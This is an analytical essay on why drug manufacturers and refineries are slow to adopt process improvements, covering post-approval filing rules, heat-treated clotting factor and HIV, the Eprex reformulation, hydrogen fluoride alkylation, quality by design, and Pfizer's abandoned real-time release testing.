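The industry often cites single-use equipment as an example of slow acceptance. Manufacturers of biological drugs traditionally grew cells in steel tanks, which they had to clean and sterilize between batches. Single-use systems replace the tanks with sterile plastic bags that are thrown away after each batch, which removes the risk of carrying residue into the next one. Jornitz estimated that the equipment, now common, took 15 to 20 years to gain acceptance. This is one executive's estimate, and he did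 not say how much each cause contributed to the delay. Suppliers presumably needed some of those years to make larger and stronger bags and to show that the plastic didn't leach chemicals into the drug, and it was sensible for manufacturers to wait for that evidence.

There are also fewer independent sources than publications. Roger Nosal, a former Pfizer vice president, co-wrote the Pfizer study and the 2025 case studies, and he spoke at the 2020 workshop. Vinther led the 18-company study and told Shanley about the 55 vaccine versions. Their employers would save money if regulators required fewer filings. Their belief that filings are the main reason for underinvestment therefore needs support from other sources, though this is no reason to doubt their counts, which come from company records.

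### Other reasons to keep an old process

The National Academies committee, which made the most independent assessment, gave the rules less weight. It agreed that the requirements for post-approval changes impede new technology, but concluded that no barrier was likely greater than poor incentives. However, its evidence came partly from workshops where most speakers worked for companies. Several economic explanations could account for the poor incentives, and some fit the facts better than others.

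High margins on patented drugs could make companies indifferent to manufacturing costs. Suppose a drug brings in $1 billion a year and costs $150m to make. A process that cuts manufacturing costs by 10% saves $15m a year, but if it delays the launch by one month, the company loses about $83m in sales. At the 2020 workshop, Kelvin Lee, who directs a public-private institute for manufacturing biological drugs, reported that companies interviewed about new manufacturing technology could rarely find a business case for it, and many were unwilling to risk delaying a launch.

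This is a convincing reason to launch a new drug with a familiar process, but a weaker reason to keep that process once the drug is on sale, because $15m a year is still worth having. The FDA's 2004 working group cited an estimate that more efficient manufacturing could save as much as $90 billion worldwide, enough to develop 80 to 90 new drugs every year. The group wanted a more rigorous analysis, but even a fraction of that sum would be substantial. The switchover losses that Holmes and colleagues described, which rise with the profit margin, may explain more of the reluctance to change processes.

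Makers of generic drugs have the opposite problem. *Harmonizing Regulatory Frameworks for Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Lamm, Nosal and Rees, 2026) argues that differing national requirements can make new technology unaffordable for these companies, whose margins are slim. That seems plausible, because a company earning a fraction of a cent per tablet has little money for new equipment. But if high and low margins both lead to slow adoption, we can't predict from margins alone which companies will change first.

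A short remaining patent life would also discourage investment, because a brand-name drug usually loses most of its sales soon after generic versions appear. With four years of patent protection left, the company in the dryer example would buy a dryer that paid for itself in two years but not one that took 4.3 years. Slow approvals cause the longer payback, so the company's refusal would result from both the patent's expiry and the filing rules. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a measured effect.

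Companies also have less reason to adopt a new process when they have already paid for the equipment for an old one. Suppose tablets cost two cents each to make on an old line, plus one cent for the equipment, while a new line would cost 1.5 cents to run and one cent for equipment. A company building a factory should choose the new line, because each tablet would cost 2.5 cents instead of three. But a company that already owns the old line should keep it, because it can keep making tablets for two cents each instead of spending 2.5 on a new line. At the workshop, Paul Collins of Eli Lilly summarized the attitude as "why change a process that works?" He thought new technologies had a better chance with new kinds of drugs that required new methods anyway.

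Companies save new technology for new products. The economics of existing plants would lead them to do this even without a regulator. The filing rules would too, because a new drug has no approved process to amend. We therefore can't tell from this pattern which explanation is right.

The legal scholar Nicholson Price argued in *Making Do in Making Drugs* (2014) that drug manufacturing has stayed outdated because regulatory barriers are high and intellectual property gives companies only a weak incentive to invent better processes. A patent on a drying method, for example, is much harder to enforce than a patent on a drug, because anyone can buy a rival's tablet and analyze it, but the drying happens inside the rival's factory. A company can keep the method secret instead, but then other companies don't learn from it.

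Price's argument probably explains the shortage of new inventions better than it explains slow adoption. A company with a patent on the drug itself has no direct competitor making the same tablet, so it keeps the savings from a better process whether or not it can patent that process. A drug company also doesn't have to invent anything when suppliers sell the new equipment to anyone, as they do with single-use bags. Lamm and her coauthors list worries about intellectual property among the industry's self-imposed barriers, but they put more emphasis on returns and on differences between regulators.

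Regulatory and financial causes are hard to separate. When a company says it can't find a business case, it has already counted the cost of filings, duplicate production and delayed savings. In the dryer example, slow approvals more than double the time needed to recover the investment, though the dryer's price and performance stay the same. A survey in which managers blame poor returns therefore can't show how many of those projects would have gone ahead with faster approvals.

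It is more useful to compare cases in which the filing burden differs. Lamm and colleagues report that manufacturers with slim margins mostly limit innovations to drugs sold in a single market, or to technologies they can use for many products. We would expect the focus on single-market drugs if separate national approvals were a large obstacle. The focus on widely usable technologies could reflect a need to spread fixed costs, which would exist without any regulator. Figures comparing similar drugs sold in one country and in many would help.

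The clearest example of the filing system delaying an improvement is a laboratory test. Chemists use liquid chromatography to separate a drug from its impurities, and a newer version works at higher pressure and gives better results. Seymour told Shanley that the newer method is simple to validate, yet Biogen was still using the old one because approvals could take years. Technical doubt and an expensive old plant don't explain that delay very well. A company's own doubts and costs are likely to matter more when it replaces a production step, which is a bigger decision.

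## What happened when the process change was itself a safety measure?

Most of the changes in the previous section would have made drugs cheaper or more consistent. When a change could prevent infections or deaths, both delays and mistakes can kill people. In the early 1980s, manufacturers began heating blood-clotting products too late to protect thousands of patients from HIV. In 1998, Johnson & Johnson quickly removed a possible source of infection from an anemia drug, and the new version caused a different, serious illness. Many US oil refineries still use a highly toxic acid although safer substitutes exist.

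### Heating clotting factor

People with hemophilia lack a protein that blood needs to clot, most often factor VIII. During the 1970s, injections of concentrated factor VIII became their standard treatment. Manufacturers made the concentrate from the pooled plasma of 1,000 to 20,000 or more donors, so one infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. The Institute of Medicine's *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), a history commissioned by the US government, reports that contaminated concentrate infected more than 80% of hemophilia patients with hepatitis B.

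Manufacturers already knew that heat could destroy viruses in blood products, and had heated albumin, a plasma protein, since the late 1940s. But factor VIII, another plasma protein, is much more fragile, and heating destroys some of it along with the viruses. The German company Behringwerke began working on this problem in 1977. In May 1981 Germany licensed the company's process, which heated the dissolved concentrate at 60°C for 10 hours with sucrose and glycine to protect the protein.

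Behringwerke said the process destroyed about half of the factor VIII. American manufacturers put the loss at 90% or more, based on their own tests. A 50% loss doubles the plasma needed for each dose, while a 90% loss multiplies it by ten. Plasma was scarce, so if the American estimate was right, using this process for the whole supply would have eliminated at least nine doses in ten. The heated product also cost about ten times as much as the ordinary one, and German insurers paid for it only in special circumstances. Behringwerke made enough heated concentrate for about 50 patients in 1981 and 100 in 1982, and kept making the untreated kind.

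Doctors also had medical doubts. Some thought the ingredients protecting factor VIII would also protect the virus. Others feared heat would alter the protein and cause patients to develop antibodies against it, called inhibitors, which could make the treatment useless for them. To prove heating worked against hepatitis, a company had to inject the product into chimpanzees, which were scarce and expensive. Nobody had yet identified hepatitis C, the virus that caused most of the remaining hepatitis cases.

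These obstacles might have received more attention if hepatitis had seemed more urgent. Most adult patients had already been exposed to hepatitis B, and a vaccine was on the way. According to a document that the National Academies published with the history, patients believed that the benefits of the concentrate vastly outweighed its known risks. The Institute of Medicine found only limited evidence that the FDA had encouraged companies to develop a treatment. In addition, 47 states had exempted blood products from strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm even if it wasn't negligent. These exemptions probably reduced what a manufacturer stood to lose if its products infected patients.

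As an alternative to heating, Edward Shanbrom, who had helped develop factor VIII concentrate, proposed treating the plasma with detergent, which breaks open viruses that have a fatty outer layer. No company accepted his offer. Manufacturers separate plasma into several products, and treating it beforehand would have required a new license for each product. The companies were also busy with their own research on heating, and some questioned his evidence on hepatitis B. Shanbrom asked the manufacturer Armour and the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) to test the method in chimpanzees, but was told that there were too few animals and that it was not a priority. By 1995, a combination of solvent and detergent was one of the two standard treatments for factor VIII.

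By the early 1980s all the large American manufacturers were experimenting with heat, mainly to prevent hepatitis. Baxter applied for a license in June 1982, a month before federal health officials met to discuss the first AIDS cases among hemophilia patients. The Institute gives these dates for heated factor VIII:

| Company | Process | Applied | Licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxter | Dry heat, 60°C for 72–74 hours | June 1982 | March 1983 |
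| Armour | Dry heat, 60°C for 30 hours | December 1982 | January 1984 |
| Alpha | Heated in a solvent, 60°C for 20 hours | December 1982 | February 1984 |
| Cutter (later Miles) | Heated in solution, 60°C for 10 hours | August 1983 | January 1984 |
| Cutter (later Miles) | Dry heat, 68°C for 72 hours | November 1983 | February 1984 |

The FDA took between three and 14 months to license each process, which the Institute considered fast. Most of the delay came before licensing. The Institute concluded that companies could have developed heat treatment before 1980, which would have prevented many cases of AIDS. The loss of factor VIII was also less of an obstacle than Behringwerke's experience had suggested. Stabilizers such as sucrose could keep the loss below 20%, so a dose needed at most 25% more plasma.

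A license for the heated product did not require a company to stop selling the untreated one, and no manufacturer had fully switched when it received its license. By January 1983 the CDC had strong evidence that blood products transmitted AIDS, but the Institute of Medicine found that the FDA did not recall untreated concentrate when Baxter's heated version became available that year.

Officials worried that recalls would cause a shortage. In July 1983 an FDA advisory committee considered a narrower measure, the automatic recall of any batch linked to a donor suspected of having AIDS. Michael Rodell, representing the manufacturers, warned that a single frequent donor could force companies to discard between 25 million and 250 million units, when the industry made 800 million a year. The committee recommended deciding on recalls case by case. The Institute of Medicine noted that the minutes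 contain no estimate of how likely Rodell's worst case was. It also found no evidence that, earlier that year, the FDA had considered a staged recall, which would have replaced old stock as safer stock became available.

Doctors and the National Hemophilia Foundation were also slow to recommend the heated products. In October 1984 MMWR, the CDC's weekly bulletin, published new advice from the foundation's medical advisers, who had concluded that heating did not appear to cause additional side effects. *Evaluation of two viral inactivation methods* also provided laboratory evidence that heating worked against HIV. Heating concentrates with added HIV at 60°C for 20 hours reduced the virus more than 100,000-fold, to an undetectable level.

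In May 1985, more than two years after Baxter received its license, Harry Meyer of the FDA called the manufacturers together and asked them to give up their licenses for untreated products. They objected, partly because of the value of their inventory. Baxter's Hyland division alone had 18 million units it would have to rework. Ojala wrote in *Non-Heat Treat License* (1985), a memo to colleagues at Cutter, that Meyer wanted the matter "quietly solved". The memo is one company's account of the meeting, but it shows that untreated products were still legal to make long after all the main manufacturers had an approved alternative.

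France took even longer. CancerNetwork's *Securing International Blood Supply Against HIV* reports that an American company offered heated factor VIII to France in May 1983. France was building its own plant and did not import the product, because it wanted to preserve a national market. Untreated products stayed on sale until October 1985, when the social security office stopped reimbursing transfusion centers for making them.

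HIV infected more than half of the 16,000 people with hemophilia in the United States. Some became infected despite using heated concentrate. In 1988 the CDC identified 18 HIV-positive patients whose only factor VIII came from a batch that one manufacturer had heated at 60°C for 30 hours. The manufacturer withdrew the product, and Armour changed its process to 68°C for 72 hours. The fear of inhibitors also had some basis. In 1992 researchers in France and the Netherlands reported an unusual number of inhibitor cases among patients who used one European company's virus-treated product. These problems justified testing each process carefully, but they were small compared with the harm from untreated concentrate.

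### Removing albumin from Eprex

Eprex is a manufactured version of erythropoietin, a kidney hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. Johnson & Johnson sells it outside the United States, mainly for anemia caused by kidney disease or chemotherapy. The original formula was stabilized with albumin from donated human blood, which regulators worried might carry an infection. In 1998, on the instructions of European regulators, the company replaced the albumin with glycine and polysorbate 80, a synthetic detergent.

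Doctors soon saw more cases of pure red cell aplasia, in which the bone marrow almost stops producing red blood cells. The patients had developed antibodies to the drug that also attacked their own erythropoietin, so some ended up with worse anemia than before treatment and depended on transfusions. Cases peaked in France, Spain and England in 2001 and in Canada in 2002. McGill University counts 191 reports worldwide for this type of drug, 92% of them in dialysis patients who had received Eprex injections under the skin. None of the cases were in cancer patients, although many cancer patients used the drug.

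Between 2001 and 2003, the estimated rate with the new formula was 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient treated for one year), compared with 6 for the old formula, 1 for the rival drug Neorecormon and 0.2 for Epogen, the American version. The new formula was about three times as risky as the old one. But the old one was also riskier than the other two products, so removing albumin may not have been the only cause.

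Researchers proposed several explanations. While cases were still accumulating, the MUHC, McGill's hospital network in Montreal, considered the cause unknown and probably a combination of factors. GaBI Online's *Epoetin alfa and pure red cell aplasia* emphasizes that protein molecules can clump, which makes an immune reaction more likely. Poor refrigeration could also have damaged the drug. A technical investigation concluded that the syringe was the most probable cause. According to *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation*, organic compounds had leached from the uncoated rubber stoppers when the syringes contained polysorbate 80. This would explain how a new stabilizer that seemed harmless could cause problems in packaging that had worked well enough with the old one.

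The company switched to coated stoppers, while regulators advised doctors to give the drug to kidney patients through a vein. Together with better storage, these measures reduced the rate of new cases by more than 80%. Because the measures overlapped, the decline doesn't prove which explanation was right. Singapore's health regulator later reported another rise in cases, again among patients who received Eprex under the skin (HSA, *Increase in antibody mediated pure red cell aplasia (PRCA) cases*).

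This case is a good reason for regulators to demand evidence even when a change is supposed to improve safety. But an ordinary clinical trial would probably have missed the problem. At 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years, a one-year trial of 1,000 patients would have had only about a 16% chance of including at least one case, and a 95% chance would have required more than 16,000 patients. Chemical tests of the filled syringes might have found the leached compounds much sooner, although the company would still have had to guess whether they were dangerous.

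It is also unclear how much the change was supposed to improve safety. Manufacturers had been heating albumin for half a century to destroy viruses, so the remaining risk of infection was probably small. Nobody can count the infections the new formula prevented, if it prevented any.

### Replacing hydrogen fluoride in refineries

Oil refineries use a process called alkylation to make a high-octane ingredient for gasoline. Some use hydrogen fluoride (HF) as the catalyst, and it can form a toxic cloud if it escapes. *EPA rejects request to ban toxic chemical at oil refineries* (Guillén, 2025) reports that about a quarter of US refineries use HF, and that accidents such as the one at a Philadelphia refinery in June 2019 led to calls for refineries to switch to other methods.

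In the Federal Register (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes HF as lethal at 30 parts per million. It acknowledges that refineries have successfully used potentially safer alternatives, including sulfuric acid, solid catalysts and ionic liquids (salts that stay liquid at fairly low temperatures). Refineries have used sulfuric acid for decades. Chevron started the first commercial ionic-liquid unit in 2021, at a refinery in Salt Lake City that had used HF. Only a few other refineries have begun to replace HF, and more than 40 still use it.

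The EPA found estimates of $50m to $900m for modifying or replacing an HF unit. From 2014 to 2023, accidents of all kinds at the 43 refineries with HF units cost an average of $31.8m per refinery, or about $3.2m a year. At the average refinery, even a $50m change would take almost 16 years to pay for itself if it prevented all of those accidents, many of which probably did not involve HF. Six refineries accounted for 89% of the accident costs, and the other 37 averaged about $4m each over the decade.

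On these figures alone, most refiners are right not to convert, but ten years of ordinary accidents provide little evidence about the risk of a large release near a city. Suppose such a release would cost $10 billion and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening at a given refinery each year. The expected loss is then $10m a year, and avoiding it would repay a $50m conversion in five years or a $900m one in 90. Nobody knows the real cost or probability well, and much of the loss would fall on neighbors rather than on the refiner.

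In 2017 the US EPA required certain industries, including refineries, to assess whether safer technology was practicable. It dropped the requirement in 2019 and adopted a stronger one in 2024. Under the 2024 rule, refineries with HF units have until May 10, 2027 to study alternatives and introduce at least one protective measure. They don't have to replace HF, because a passive safeguard such as a blast wall can be enough.

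In March 2025 the EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on February 24, would remove these duties for existing plants and require an initial study of alternatives only for newly built processes. The public could comment until April 10. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the change, reported in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* that it was still a proposal on September 24.

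The EPA mainly argues that the benefits don't justify the cost. The protective measures would cost the affected plants, including chemical plants, an estimated total of $169m a year. Past accidents at those plants cost about $278m a year, so the measures would have to prevent roughly 60% of the damage to break even, or 75% if the cost of the required studies is included. The EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent nearly that much. However, its figures omit some kinds of harm, and past damage is a poor guide to very rare disasters.

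New Jersey has had similar state rules, but the evidence from there is inconclusive. In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates in places with such rules were no lower than the national rate. It later decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to support a conclusion.

The EPA also warns that a new process can bring new hazards, as happened with Eprex, and argues that owners are in the best position to decide. Owners know their plants best, but they have less reason than their neighbors to worry about a toxic cloud spreading beyond the plant. Frequent rule changes also give owners a reason to wait, because a refiner that starts an expensive study now might find next year that the study isn't required.

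Environmental groups also asked the EPA to ban HF in refineries under a different law, the Toxic Substances Control Act. The trade groups AFPM and API, which represent refiners and oil companies, replied that HF was already among the most closely regulated industrial chemicals. The EPA refused in May 2025. In its view, risk evaluations under this law need not cover accidental releases that don't lead to regular and predictable exposure (National Law Review, *EPA Denies TSCA Section 21 Petition Concerning Prohibition of Hydrogen Fluoride*, 2025). This excludes the main danger of HF. The environmental groups sued in July 2025 (National Law Review, *Community and Environmental NGOs File Suit After EPA Denies TSCA Section 21*, 2025).

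### What caused the delays

Three selected cases can't establish how often companies delay safety changes or how often such changes do harm. They can still show that the obstacles differ:

| | Clotting factor | Eprex | Hydrogen fluoride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lost factor VIII, scarce plasma, unsold stock | No sign that it caused delay | $50m to $900m per unit |
| Doubt | Inhibitors; whether heating worked | Too little before the change | New hazards; uncertain benefit |
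| Rules | Discouraged the detergent method; allowed untreated sales | Required the change | No duty to replace HF |
| What ended the delay | Heating research, AIDS, pressure from regulators and payers | There was little delay | Most refineries have not switched |

Slow approval was a smaller problem in these cases than in those of the previous section. The FDA licensed heated factor VIII within 14 months, but companies had given the work little priority for years before that. Refiners do not need a drug-style license to change a catalyst, yet most of those using HF have kept it. Faster approvals would therefore do little to speed up a safety change that producers have no strong reason to develop or pay for.

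The early cost estimates for heat treatment also turned out to be too high. Behringwerke at first lost at least half of its factor VIII to heating, but stabilizers later reduced the loss to less than a fifth. Companies learned this through experiments they could have started sooner.

How quickly a manufacturer should introduce a change depends partly on how dangerous the existing product is. By 1983 there was strong evidence that untreated clotting factor could transmit a fatal disease, so delaying the switch was dangerous even though the new processes were imperfect. Albumin in Eprex posed a much smaller risk, so the company could have introduced the new formula in one country and watched for side effects before selling it elsewhere. That would have exposed far fewer patients to the faulty syringes.

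## What did quality by design change, and did it speed adoption?

In 2004 the FDA found that drug companies rarely improved approved processes, partly because nobody had shown what would happen at settings other than the approved ones. Quality by design was meant to fix this. A company would study its process thoroughly before applying for approval, and in return it could adjust the process later without asking permission each time. Many companies now do at least some of this research. The freedom to make changes has been harder to get, and there is little evidence that the method has led companies to improve their processes sooner.

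### From a target to a control strategy

A company starts by describing what the finished drug should do for the patient, along with its dose, how the patient takes it, how quickly it dissolves and how long it keeps. For a hypothetical blood pressure drug, this target profile might call for a 50 mg tablet that dissolves within 30 minutes and lasts two years on the shelf. Yu and colleagues report that companies have often wasted time and money because they hadn't defined the product well enough before developing it.

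The company then identifies the critical quality attributes, the properties that must stay within limits to protect the patient. Yu and colleagues judge whether an attribute is critical by how badly a patient could be harmed if it fell outside its limits, regardless of how likely that is or how easily a test would catch it. The amount of drug in each tablet is therefore critical even in a plant that has always kept it within limits.

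Next, the company looks for the ingredient properties and machine settings that affect those attributes. There are usually too many to study them all, so its scientists use chemistry and past experience to rank them by risk, then run experiments on the highest-ranked ones. They vary several settings together according to a plan, because changing one at a time can miss effects that only appear in combination.

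The company can use the results to map a design space, meaning the combinations of inputs and settings shown to give acceptable quality. It proposes the design space to the regulator, which reviews it. After approval, the company can change inputs and settings within the design space without notifying anyone, but going outside it normally counts as a post-approval change.

Finally, the company sets a control strategy, the planned checks and adjustments that keep the process on target. Traditionally, companies fixed the settings within narrow limits and relied on extensive testing of the finished product. A company with a design space can vary the settings and test less at the end. In the most advanced version, instruments measure the material during production and the machines adjust automatically. This can make real-time release testing possible, in which the company releases a batch based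 on those measurements instead of laboratory tests on finished tablets.

### A tablet with two settings

Suppose the granules for the blood pressure tablet need to leave the dryer with between 1.5% and 2.5% water. Wetter granules make tablets that break down on the shelf, and drier ones make tablets that crumble. The company dries nine small batches at different air temperatures and for different times, and measures the water left in each:

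| Air temperature | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50°C | 3.1% (too wet) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 60°C | 2.6% (too wet) | 2.0% | 1.4% (too dry) |
| 70°C | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% (too dry) |

A simple formula fits these results:

water (%) = 2.0 − 0.05 × (temperature − 60) − 0.06 × (minutes − 30)

Batches vary a little, so the company leaves a margin. Its design space is every combination of a temperature from 50°C to 70°C and a time from 20 to 40 minutes for which the formula gives between 1.6% and 2.4% water.

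The plant normally dries at 60°C for 30 minutes, which leaves 2.0% water. To save time, the manager wants to use 65°C for 26 minutes. The formula gives 2.0 − 0.25 + 0.24 = 1.99%, which is inside the design space, so the plant can switch the next morning. If the company had instead filed 60°C and 30 minutes as fixed settings, it would probably have had to file the change with the regulator first.

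Drying at 65°C for 36 minutes would be outside the design space, because the formula gives 2.0 − 0.25 − 0.36 = 1.39% water. Either change alone would have been fine, since raising only the temperature leaves 1.75% water and extending only the time leaves 1.64%. A company that had varied one setting at a time could easily have concluded that both changes were safe together.

The formula also predicts a good result for 75°C and 18 minutes, but the company never tested a temperature that high or a time that short, so using those settings would also require new evidence and a filing. Switching to a different kind of dryer would require them too. A design space makes it easier to adjust a process than to replace one, and many of the improvements companies put off are replacements.

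Another difficulty is that a design space found with small batches may not hold in full-size equipment. According to Yu and colleagues, engineers still scale up largely by rules of thumb and trial and error, so a company may have to justify its design space again at commercial scale. (AI developers have a similar problem with proxy runs.)

Studying the process can improve quality even if the company never changes a setting. Suppose the water content must be between 1.5% and 2.5%, and it averages 2.0% with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. Engineers measure the capability of a centered process by dividing the width of the acceptable range by six standard deviations, which here gives 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67. If the variation follows a normal distribution, about one batch in 22 is too wet or too dry. Stopping the dryer when a moisture probe reads 2.0%, instead of after a fixed time, might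 halve the standard deviation. The capability would then be 1.33, and about one batch in 16,000 would fail.

### Rules for later changes

Regulators adopted quality by design through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where they and the drug industry agree on technical guidelines for use in many countries. The first version of the ICH's Q8 guideline appeared in 2006, and members agreed on Q12 in November 2019.

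| Guideline | Subject | How it bears on process changes |
|---|---|---|
| ICH Q8 | Developing the drug product | Introduces the design space |
| ICH Q9 | Managing risks to quality | Helps a company choose which inputs and settings to study |
| ICH Q10 | The company's quality system | Describes how a company should control its own changes |
| ICH Q11 | Developing the active ingredient | Extends the method to the active ingredient |
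| ICH Q12 | Managing a drug after approval | Separates changes that need a filing from those that don't |

ICH Q12 deals most directly with the burden of filings. A company can propose a list of "established conditions", the manufacturing details needed to ensure quality, and state what kind of filing a change to each would need. It can change other details under its own quality system. For the blood pressure tablet, the permitted combinations of drying temperature and time would probably be an established condition, while how often the dryer shakes its filter might not be.

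A change protocol is useful when a company already knows what it wants to change. Suppose the company plans to install the same dryer at a second factory. It could agree with the regulator in advance to make three batches there, check their water content and how fast the tablets dissolve, and store samples for six months. If everything passes, the company might only have to notify the regulator instead of waiting for approval. This should reduce delay because the company knows what evidence will be enough before it spends the money, which is also why published criteria sped up approvals in Stern's study of medical devices.

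So far, few companies have used established conditions outside Japan. Nakayama, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Established Conditions and Use of Quality by Design Principles*, surveyed members of Japan's drug industry association, including local branches of foreign companies. Sixty of the 66 companies replied. Between November 2019 and April 2024, they proposed established conditions in 5 of 85 new drug applications in the United States, 3 of 107 in the EU and 64 of 191 in Japan. Some answers were inconsistent, so these figures are approximate.

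Since 2005, applications in Japan have had to mark manufacturing details with symbols that indicate what kind of filing a later change will need. This is nearly the same as using established conditions, so the Japanese figure doesn't show that companies chose to adopt the new tool. The EU had no legal basis for established conditions at the time of the survey. The United States is therefore the fairest test, and only four of the 21 companies that had applied there had used established conditions.

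The most common reason for not using established conditions was that nobody required them. Some companies saw no clear benefit, and others worried that an unfamiliar concept would delay the review, which is reasonable given how much a delayed launch can cost. American companies may also need established conditions less, since existing guidance already lets them classify a change by its risk when they plan it. For the United States, 44% of respondents preferred to classify changes at that point, and 31% preferred to do so during the review of the original application.

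Seven companies had tried established conditions in a total of 19 US filings for drugs already on sale, where a delay matters less. Starting with these drugs is a sensible way to gain experience and may lead to wider use. Of 34 companies asked about their plans for US applications, five intended to use established conditions and 13 were considering it.

International agreement on ICH Q12 hasn't produced uniform practice either. Nakayama and colleagues report that by December 2024 only three countries had fully implemented the guideline, nine were preparing to, and four hadn't started. A company that sells a drug in 60 countries would still face different procedures in most of them.

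### How many companies use quality by design

*Implementation of Quality by Design (QbD) Principles in Regulatory Dossiers* (ter Horst, Turimella and colleagues, 2021) has the most detailed count, which uses the public assessment reports for all 494 medicines that the EU approved from 2014 to 2019. Of these, 271 had full applications rather than the shorter ones used for generics and certain other drugs. Companies had developed 104 of the 271, or 38%, with full quality by design. The share was 52% in 2014, between 32% and 37% in each of the next four years, and 43% in 2019, so it didn't rise over the period.

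Adoption had grown somewhat before that. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) counted eight submissions using quality by design in 2013, whereas ter Horst and colleagues found between 21 and 29 approvals a year from 2014, including generics. The two counts may use different definitions. Among generic drugs, none of the 29 approved in 2014 and 2015 used the method, but 14 of the 68 approved over the next four years did.

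Most of the companies that used quality by design did not claim a design space, the part of the method that would have let them change settings without a filing. Among the 104 products with full applications, the share with a design space rose from 6% in 2016 to 35% in 2018.

These figures depend on what companies and regulators chose to write down. A company could use the method without naming it in its application, and might do so to avoid questions during review. At a 2014 workshop, regulators noted that companies used the terms in different ways, which led to more of these questions. In a 2012 survey cited by ter Horst and colleagues, between 54% and 76% of respondents from companies, universities and regulators said they used several of the tools. Actual use of the experiments and risk rankings is therefore probably higher than 38%.

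Nakayama and colleagues report much higher figures for Japan, but they used a different measure, counting any new drug whose review report used a term such as "critical quality attributes". By that measure, one of 26 new drugs showed signs of quality by design in 2009, 26 of 43 in 2018 and 34 of 45 in 2023. According to an earlier Japanese study that ter Horst and colleagues cite, an average of only 2% of drugs had a design space between 2009 and 2018, with no increase over time. Companies in Japan seem to have widely adopted the analysis but almost never the flexibility of a design space.

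A larger European review covers 1,780 products approved from 2009 to 2023. Relatively few of them used quality by design or described parts of it in their applications, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's report on the study. The researchers were still encouraging companies to adopt it almost 15 years after the main guideline took its current form.

Cost explains some of the reluctance. Companies have to do much of the work during development, before they know whether the drug will succeed. If the extra studies cost $2m per drug and one drug in four reaches the market, the company spends $8m for each product that can benefit. Companies may also fear that a competitor will file first. In the 2012 survey, more than half of the industry respondents were neutral or disagreed when asked whether quality by design gave a better return on investment.

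A consultant writing in BioProcess International in 2014 argued that adoption was slow because companies tend to wait until the FDA requires something. He also wrote that many managers had finished their education before universities taught quality by design, and that expectations were unclear for products such as inhalers and sterile drugs. His firm worked in this area, so he had an interest in finding a need for training. But his point about waiting for a mandate is consistent with the later survey on established conditions.

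### The relief that companies expected

In 2005 Janet Woodcock, then an FDA deputy commissioner, described the aim as an efficient and flexible industry that reliably makes high-quality drugs "without extensive regulatory oversight". Ten years into the FDA's quality initiative, when she was running its drug center, she acknowledged that companies were still resisting the investment. Pink Sheet's *Slogging Toward Quality by Design* quotes her as saying, "It's time to get on with it." Others at the FDA and in the industry thought the method was spreading, although manufacturers were often unwilling to reveal how much it saved them. That secrecy would itself slow adoption, since a company deciding whether to invest couldn't learn much from its competitors' results.

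Companies had also expected fewer filings in return for their work. Pink Sheet's *Regulatory Relief Explored for QbD Use in Post-Approval Changes* reports that this had not happened, because the FDA's guidance on manufacturing changes did not support decisions based on science and risk. FDA officials agreed with the companies and said that the agency should update its guidance.

### Why Pfizer gave up real-time release testing

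Pfizer adopted real-time release testing, one of the most advanced forms of quality by design, and then abandoned it. Regulators had approved it for seven of the company's products, which in principle allowed Pfizer to release batches using measurements taken during production. Roger Nosal, then in charge of global manufacturing submissions at Pfizer, explained why the company had stopped at the National Academies' 2020 workshop.

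The system relied on near-infrared probes, which shine light on the material. A statistical model then estimates a property such as the drug content from the wavelengths the material absorbs. The company builds the model by comparing the probe's readings with laboratory results, and has to adjust it when, for example, the probe becomes less sensitive or a supplier's ingredient changes slightly.

According to the slides for the talk (Nosal, 2020, in *Regulatory Challenges to Pharmaceutical Innovation*), Pfizer had to file a specification that included both the real-time tests and the traditional laboratory tests, with validation for both. The application also had to describe the near-infrared model in detail, including sample sizes and calibration, so Pfizer couldn't manage those details under its own quality system. If it adjusted a probe's sensitivity or modified the model's algorithm, it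 had to make a post-approval submission. The National Academies summary records Nosal's conclusion that these submissions "negated the business case".

Suppose each of the seven models needed one adjustment a year, and each adjustment needed a filing in four countries, about the average for changes at Pfizer. Pfizer would then make 28 filings a year for as long as the drugs stayed on sale. It could handle 28 more on top of its roughly 4,000 submissions a year, but their cost would reduce the savings from skipping some laboratory tests. While a country reviewed an adjustment, Pfizer would also have to keep using the outdated model there or go back to the laboratory tests.

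Regulators had reason to be careful, because the model helps determine whether a batch reaches patients, and a bad adjustment could let faulty batches through for months before anyone noticed. Nosal quoted regulators who said they lacked the experience to relax the requirements for a new technology. Keeping the traditional tests in the specification also gave the company a way to check the model.

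A new submission for every routine adjustment is harder to justify. A change protocol would suit this problem well. The company and the regulator could agree in advance how closely the adjusted model has to match the laboratory results on a set number of samples, and the company could report successful adjustments once a year. Nosal doesn't say whether Pfizer proposed this. He also doesn't name the products or give the costs, and the account comes only from the company, so readers can't tell how close the decision was.

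Other companies faced the same difficulty. Christine Moore of Merck told the workshop that some new technologies need regular upkeep, such as recalibrating a model, and that regulators had not adapted their procedures to allow for it. Nosal also presented an analysis of 57 applications in which the volume of manufacturing information grew by about 30% between 1999 and 2019. He argued that more information in an application does not improve the drug but gives the company more to maintain. Because Pfizer measured its process more closely, it had more to file than if it had kept testing finished tablets.

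### Continuous manufacturing and early talks with the FDA

In continuous manufacturing, ingredients flow into the line without interruption, and each step passes its output directly to the next. The equipment is smaller, and a company can make more by running the line longer instead of building larger machines. Controlling the line depends on the measurements and process knowledge that quality by design encourages, so the uptake of continuous manufacturing is a fair indication of how far companies have moved toward the more ambitious uses of quality by design.

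The technology also raises questions that the older rules didn't cover. A company has to define a batch for a line with no natural stopping point, and show with data how long the line can safely run. It has to trace which ingredients went into which tablets. If a feeder jams for a minute, the company needs to know how much material to throw away.

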